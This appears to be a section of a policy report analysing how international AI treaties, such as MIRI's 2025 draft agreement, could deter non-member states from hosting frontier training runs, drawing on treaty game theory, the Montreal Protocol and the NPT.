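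The chance of being stopped is the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance of an effective response. If these are 80% and 50%, *q* is 40% and the developer in the first row gains $0.8 billion by moving. Perfect detection would raise *q* to 50%, barely enough to deter the developer. Improving the response from 50% to 75% would raise *q* to 60% and turn the gain into a loss of $1 billion. Better satellites therefore help less than a credible response plan.

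The host accepts the developer's offer if the income and influence it would gain are worth more than the penalties it expects. Suppose it would earn $100 million in fees and values access to the model at $300 million. The coalition threatens to cut off its chips, which would end the host's plans for 500 MW of lawful AI sites. If the host would receive a tenth of those sites' value, it would lose $5 billion. Considering only its own interests, it should refuse the developer once it thinks a cutoff is more than 8% likely.

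But the developer can share its gain with the host. If it offers the whole $0.8 billion, the host can accept up to a 24% chance of a cutoff. A host with plans for only 50 MW would lose $0.5 billion in a cutoff, so it should accept the offer even if a cutoff were certain. Chip cutoffs are most effective against countries like the UAE and Malaysia, which have large AI industries to lose, and least effective against countries that are already isolated.

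### Why broad agreements tend to be shallow

No authority can force a country to join a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that countries join and comply because it serves their interests. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives the usual test, which is that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett showed how few treaties pass. In a simple version of his model, each unit of restraint benefits every country by 1, and a country that provides *x* units pays a cost of *x*²/2. A country acting alone provides one unit. The *k* members of a treaty take one another's benefits into account and provide *k* units each. A member that leaves saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs and loses 2(*k* − 1) in benefits, because it and the remaining members all do less. Its net gain from leaving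 is

$$G = \frac{k^2-1}{2} - 2(k-1) = \frac{(k-1)(k-3)}{2}.$$

A member's gain from leaving the treaty is zero if the treaty has three members and positive if it has more. In a treaty with ten members, each would gain 31.5 by leaving, whether the world has 20 countries or 200.

Negotiators can attract more members by demanding less, since each member then has less to gain by leaving. They can also leave out whatever is hardest to check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. The autumn 2026 declarations on AI similarly have many signatories but demand little of them.

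AI differs from Barrett's model in one way that makes an effective treaty easier and another that makes it harder. The United States and China have received about 82% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, so a treaty with very few members could cover most of it. But the benefits of each country's restraint may not add up, because one outsider that trains a model dangerous to everyone can cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

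### Penalties for outsiders

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy he called a climate club. Members would meet a common target for carbon prices and charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stayed out. In his simulations of 15 regions, no substantial coalition was stable without a penalty on non-members, but fairly small tariffs produced a large coalition.

Adding a penalty to the model above shows why. Suppose every member imposes a loss of *τ* on each outsider. A country that leaves a treaty of *k* members then faces *k* − 1 penalties, and it stays if

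$$\frac{(k-1)(k-3)}{2} \le \tau(k-1), \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \le 3 + 2\tau.$$

With *τ* at 3.5, a treaty with ten members is stable. Each new member adds to the pressure on the remaining outsiders, so joining becomes more attractive as the treaty grows.

The formula leaves out the harm the penalty does to members. Withholding chips reduces Nvidia's sales and may lose Washington an ally. In July 2026, the United States exempted its largest Emirati customers from chip licenses. If outsiders expect such exemptions, they have less reason to join.

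### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that used trade penalties successfully. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators. They also agreed to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, and later extended the ban to exports and to products containing them. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it was following the treaty's rules. Every UN member state has now ratified the treaty.

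The trade rules made staying out less profitable, because a refrigerator factory in a non-member state would lose its customers abroad. The threat to enforce them was credible because they also served members' own interests, by keeping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members rarely had to carry out the threat, but they also offered rewards. In 1990 they agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. Chemical companies had also begun to develop substitutes, so no one can say how many countries would have joined because of the trade rules alone.

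AI chips, like CFCs, have only a few producers, so banning chip sales to outsiders is practical. A coalition can also shut a holdout's trained models out of its markets, much as the EU AI Act excludes non-compliant systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists market exclusion among the possible incentives in an AI treaty, but it doesn't deter a government that wants a model for its own army.

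The Protocol also shows how slowly evidence of cheating can emerge. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The report came about six years after the rise began, even though China was a member and scientists could measure the gas from other countries. About 15 consecutive 145-day training runs would fit in that time.

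### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but four countries built weapons outside it.

| Country | Relation to the NPT | Help from abroad | Response |
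|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Canadian reactor and American heavy water | Suppliers tightened exports after its 1974 test, then reopened civilian trade in 2008 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands, Chinese assistance | American sanctions, mostly lifted after September 2001 |
| Israel | Never joined; has never confirmed its weapons | French reactor | Little lasting penalty |
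| North Korea | Joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 | Soviet training and research reactor, Pakistani centrifuge technology | UN sanctions from 2006, but testing continued |

All four governments put *V* in the developer's condition so high that the penalties didn't change their decision. The penalties also weakened when an outsider became useful. Washington wanted India as a partner and needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Its treatment of the UAE in 2026 suggests it would make similar exceptions for AI.

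Supplier controls have a stronger record than punishment. All four countries relied on foreign equipment or designs, and India's nuclear test led suppliers to coordinate their export rules. AI should be easier to control through suppliers because an AI chip loses most of its value in about four years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. However, a training run takes months rather than the many years the nuclear programs took, which makes AI harder to control.

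A country can also accept inspections without joining a treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Gulf state that didn't want to join an AI treaty could make a similar arrangement with its chip supplier, and the coalition would get most of the information it needed.

### How the MIRI draft treats non-members

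The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. Its goal is to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. The example run of 5×10^26 FLOP from earlier sections is 500 times the limit.

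| Article | Effect on non-members |
|---|---|
| I | Only members may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to ASI. Members must help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to prevent its development elsewhere. |
| VI | Members presume denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making tools to non-members. Other advanced chips need authorization. |
| VII | Inspectors monitor members' chips, including any that foreigners rent remotely. |
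| VIII | Members may not fund, host, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research. |
| X | Members are encouraged, but not obliged, to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member states. |
| XII | Members may act against a non-member's ASI project, with force as a last resort. |
| XV | A departing member gives 12 months' notice and removes or disables its large clusters. Article XII still applies to it. |

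Article VI would do the most to prevent a relocated run, because it applies before a site exists. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option that would also ban non-members from renting chips or using AI models in member states.

Article X contains the largest gap. A member has 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but a non-member has no such duty, so the coalition has to rely on satellites, defectors and spies. Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more in other countries. They suggest visiting unusually large power users, including aluminum smelters, to check that nobody has turned them into data centers, but visits in a holdout country would need that country's permission.

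A definition in Article II also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to create ASI. A holdout could therefore become a target under Article XII for training an ordinary commercial model the size of GPT-4 (about 2×10^25 FLOP), even though it never accepted the limits.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same rules for non-members as the MIRI draft but gives small members more power. A council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states makes most decisions by majority vote. All members vote in a conference and contribute to the budget. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China initially make up the whole council and pay for it. Malaysia or Kazakhstan would pay less as a member under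 the MIRI draft but would have little say over rules that apply on its own territory.

### Other proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without certification couldn't import advanced chips. The agreement would require much less of a host country than a ban on frontier training, so more governments might accept it. Certification could also require large sites to report their power and computing use.

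Under Plan A, a bilateral deal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their computing power, train only in audited clusters, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to their messages, code and computing logs. These inspectors might notice a team preparing to train abroad even if the foreign site stayed hidden, but neither plan would reveal a holdout's own project.

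Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the two governments would only warn each other before large runs. This might be easier to negotiate because neither would have to stop. He stresses that a real agreement would also depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services.

### How a holdout can weaken an agreement between others

A holdout with no AI ambitions can still be a problem, because members may use it to cheat. In an essay answering objections about non-members, MIRI warns that a member could secretly move research to an unmonitored country, and that researchers could move there too. Even if no one cheats, having to monitor these countries makes membership more expensive.

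Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides a way to estimate how much that expense matters. In his model a leading and a following country agree to pause, and one of them considers advancing in secret. Let *C* be the value of cooperating, *R* the value of an open race and *T* the value of getting away with cheating. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average and the other side has *w* months to respond, it catches the cheater in time with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

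$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}.$$

Gan assumes values of 2.5 for *C*, 1.0 for *R* and 3.2 for *T*. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That chance is enough because a cheater gains only a little more than by cooperating if undetected, and loses a lot if caught.

Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a cheater could catch up faster each year. The time needed falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Countries won't pay more for monitoring than they gain from the agreement, and in Gan's example the cost becomes too high after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

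These payoffs are assumptions, so the dates are only illustrations, but they suggest how a few holdouts could undermine a treaty without training anything. If searching the Gulf, Central Asia and Southeast Asia doubled the cost of monitoring, the United States and China might never reach a deal. For the same reason, cheap access to a host country's electricity records could be worth a lot to both countries.

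### Objections and replies

Holdouts can object that the coalition has no right to set rules for them, since under general international law a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't consented to it. Refusing to sell them chips is easy to defend because countries control their own exports, but sabotage and military strikes are much harder to justify.

Scher and colleagues reply that ASI built anywhere would threaten every country, and they base Article XII on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. But the Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and even lawyers who accept earlier action usually require an imminent attack, so a training run fits poorly. Scher and colleagues also cite UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT. The Security Council imposed those sanctions and has authority over all UN members, which an AI coalition would lack.

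The draft restricts the use of force. A state must normally try sanctions and other pressure first, publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat ends. The council reviews each action afterwards, but its decisions need consensus, so if the United States bombed a data center in a holdout state, it could block a finding that it had acted wrongly. The large council in the book's version would be a better safeguard.

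Escalation is an even more serious concern than legality. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but the target and its allies do not. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly improves deterrence and makes it less likely to be carried out. That may be true for a small host country without powerful allies. They cite precedents including cyber sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear sites, but acknowledge that precedent shows only that governments can take such steps, not that the steps will work.

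Skeptics also doubt that members would comply. The American defense policy institute NIPP (2026) argues that China would sign an AI treaty and then cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. To address this, the MIRI draft would let the United States and China each run their own verification. AI Frontiers adds that chip production records would make it difficult to hide a large project. These replies are reasonable for sites inside China but weaker for a Chinese project in a country that admits neither side's inspectors.

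A great power that refuses to join poses the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They expect that most other states would follow if those two agreed, and MIRI would encourage them by offering access to the coalition's computers, technical help and payment of part of the monitoring costs. MIRI aims for participation at least as wide as the NPT's, but four new nuclear states have emerged under the NPT, and by MIRI's reasoning even one ASI project would be too many.

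### A 290-day run in a holdout

Suppose a holdout has a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and begins a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's. That is twice the computation of the 145-day run in earlier sections, so at the same 40% utilization it would take about 290 days. The run would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP on the first day. The coalition can't prevent that violation once the chips are running, but it could still keep the developer from finishing the model.

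Suppose analysts need 60 days to notice that the site is operating, and governments need another 60 to agree that it is probably training a model and 90 more to impose penalties. The penalties would then have 80 days to work before a 290-day run ended, but they would come 65 days after the end of the 145-day run.

Some responses are much faster than others:

- If a company from a member state runs the site, its home government can order it to stop, perhaps within days.
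- The host can cut off the electricity at once.
- Sanctions can start quickly. The Security Council acted five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, yet North Korea went on testing.
- Sabotage or a military strike could stop the run, at the risk of a wider conflict.

The host's power switch is the best of these, so the coalition should concentrate on persuading the host. In the first example, the developer could offer the host up to $0.8 billion. The coalition could outbid it with aid or lawful chips, although paying hosts to stop forbidden runs might encourage other countries to accept such runs.

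Cutting off new chips after the run has started would achieve little. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, the run would take about six days longer. At 20% a year, it would take about a month longer. An earlier cutoff would be far more effective. If only half the chips had arrived, the run would take 19 months, and if only a tenth had arrived, it would take almost eight years.

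A new campus takes about 20 months to build, so the coalition could have around 900 days between the start of construction and the end of the run. Waiting for training to begin would use up two-thirds of that time. A lease in an existing data center would give much less warning.

Better training methods would shorten the run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the same holdout could match today's 10^27 FLOP model with far less:

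| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents | H100s needed to finish in 290 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290 days | 100,000 | 130 MW |
| 1 | 3.3×10^26 | 96 days | 33,000 | 43 MW |
| 2 | 1.1×10^26 | 32 days | 11,000 | 14 MW |
| 3 | 3.7×10^25 | 11 days | 3,700 | 5 MW |

If training becomes three times as efficient every year, then after three years the original site could finish the same run in 11 days instead of 290, too fast for almost any diplomatic response. A smaller site could take the full 290 days while drawing less power than satellites can reliably detect. Cutting off a holdout's chip supply wouldn't offset these gains, because its existing chips wear out much more slowly than efficiency improves.

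This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training. MIRI thinks a holdout with few chips would need many years to make up for the shortage through its own research. The table's estimates are more pessimistic because they are based on the assumption that researchers everywhere keep publishing improvements. It also matters whether the coalition has paused, because if its members keep advancing, a holdout that matches today's best model in three years will still be far behind them.

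### A small host and a major power

Kazakhstan, Malaysia and the UAE import their AI chips. A coalition that included the main producers could refuse to supply an undeclared site, or make power reports and inspections a condition of sale. MIRI points out that single companies dominate several stages of the supply chain: Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

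China doesn't depend on a coalition's permission in the same way. The Huawei site at Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about a year. Huawei's planned 2026 output of its leading chip, if installed at one site, could finish it in about two months. A ban on chip-making tools would slow the growth of China's computing power but leave it with enough for such a run. Because China has nuclear weapons, strikes on its data centers would be extraordinarily dangerous, and tariffs large enough to change its policy would also hurt the coalition.

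The United States would be even harder to pressure, since it has most of the world's AI computing power and designs the leading chips. Other countries could withhold processors, memory and manufacturing tools, but this would not affect sites already running, and Washington could retaliate.

A great power has to want the agreement for its own reasons. Daley argues that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, and that a government expecting a lasting lead may prefer secrecy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much breaking it first would improve a country's chance of winning the race. Rivals of similar strength have less time to react. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much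 monitoring.

Relocation could even help sustain such an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that two rivals could place important AI sites in third countries, where others could seize or disable them if either side withdrew. The host would then be a guarantor of the treaty, if both sides trusted it.

A major power could also protect a holdout. If China supplied the chips, the coalition would have little to withhold from the host, and its best chance of stopping the project would be a deal with China.
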